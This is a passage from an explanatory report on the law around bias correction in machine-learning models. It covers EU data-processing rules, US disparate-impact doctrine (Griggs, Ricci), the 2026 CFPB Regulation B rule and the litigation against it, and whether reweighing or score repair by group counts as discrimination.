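These conditions suit some pre-processing methods better than others. A developer can fit LEACE, delete the ethnicity labels and keep using the fitted map. Repair by rank needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as the system runs, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. Deletion also makes it harder to notice if a gap reopens when the population changes, and the ban on sharing could keep the data from an outside auditor. If methods such as H-SAL improve, a developer may find it harder to argue that correcting bias strictly requires labels, although checking the correction would still require them.

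Article 4a permits this processing but does not require the newly covered organisations to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked for the exception to remain limited to strict necessity, with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps that limit. As of July 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR still had to go through the legislative process, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026).

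### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in American law

American law distinguishes disparate treatment (treating people differently because of a protected attribute) from disparate impact (using a neutral practice that disproportionately harms a group without a legitimate justification). A lender that deletes the race column no longer uses race openly, but its model can still have a disparate impact if it uses postcodes, which can correlate with race.

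In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in employment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), it considered when an employer may take race into account to avoid such a claim. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates did much better than Black candidates and it feared a disparate-impact claim. The Court held that this was disparate treatment of the candidates who had passed. An employer may take such a step only if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact, and a statistical gap alone is not enough. But the Court said that employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity.

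Federal agencies have since turned against disparate-impact claims. An executive order of April 2025 made it government policy to eliminate this kind of liability "to the maximum degree possible". In lending, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act had recognised disparate impact since the Federal Reserve wrote them in the 1970s. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule in effect since 21 July, states that the act does not recognise it.

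The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other attributes but, unlike the employment and housing statutes, does not mention the effects of a practice. Opponents replied that Congress knew of *Griggs* and that a 1976 Senate report expressly said courts and agencies could look at effects. They also argued that intent is hard to prove when an AI model makes the decision. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

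The Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes it as the second such case.

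An executive order or agency rule can't repeal a statute, so disparate-impact claims remain available under the employment and housing statutes, including for mortgages, and under some state laws. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act allows them. Some lenders therefore asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their decisions.

### Whether correction by group is itself discrimination

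Lipton and colleagues argued that the law should not treat a classifier that reconstructs sex from hair length any better than one that uses sex openly. The same dispute now extends to reweighing and repair. *Griggs* and *Ricci* were about diplomas and exams rather than training data, so both sides have to argue by analogy.

Those who consider such corrections unlawful can point out that reweighing gives a record more or less influence because of the person's race or sex. The developer does this to change the groups' results, much as New Haven discarded its exam to avoid a racial gap. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a related argument in a suit against New Jersey, which adopted a broad disparate-impact rule in December 2025. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's claim that the surest way to comply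 is to make race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on the claim when the article appeared in September 2026.

The CFPB's new rule could strengthen this argument. According to Cullen LLP's *CFPB Issues Final Rule Amending Regulation B*, the rule still prohibits neutral criteria that act as proxies if a lender designs or applies them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected attribute. A model that a developer deliberately trained to favour features typical of women might fit that description, even if applicants' sex is not one of its inputs.

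Defenders of reweighing can answer that the finished classifier treats any two applicants with the same features alike. The developer chooses the weights before anyone applies, which is more like designing a fair test than cancelling the results of one. If prejudiced employers produced the labels, correcting the labels removes disparate treatment that the classifier would otherwise continue. Opponents of the CFPB's rule also noted that the bureau gave no examples of lenders using protected attributes to avoid disparate-impact claims, and that credit, unlike a promotion, is not a contest for a fixed number of places.

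This defence works better for some methods than for others. Repair by rank changes an applicant's score according to their group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-off scores, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that applied the repair to a hiring test, or used Lipton and colleagues' separate thresholds on test scores, would come very close to doing what the Act forbids.

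A lender can train several models without race, measure the gap each produces between racial groups, and choose the one with the smallest gap among those that predict repayment equally well. Neither training nor scoring then uses any applicant's race. A critic could still object that race influenced the choice of model, but the lender would have a business reason for using any of these equally accurate models.
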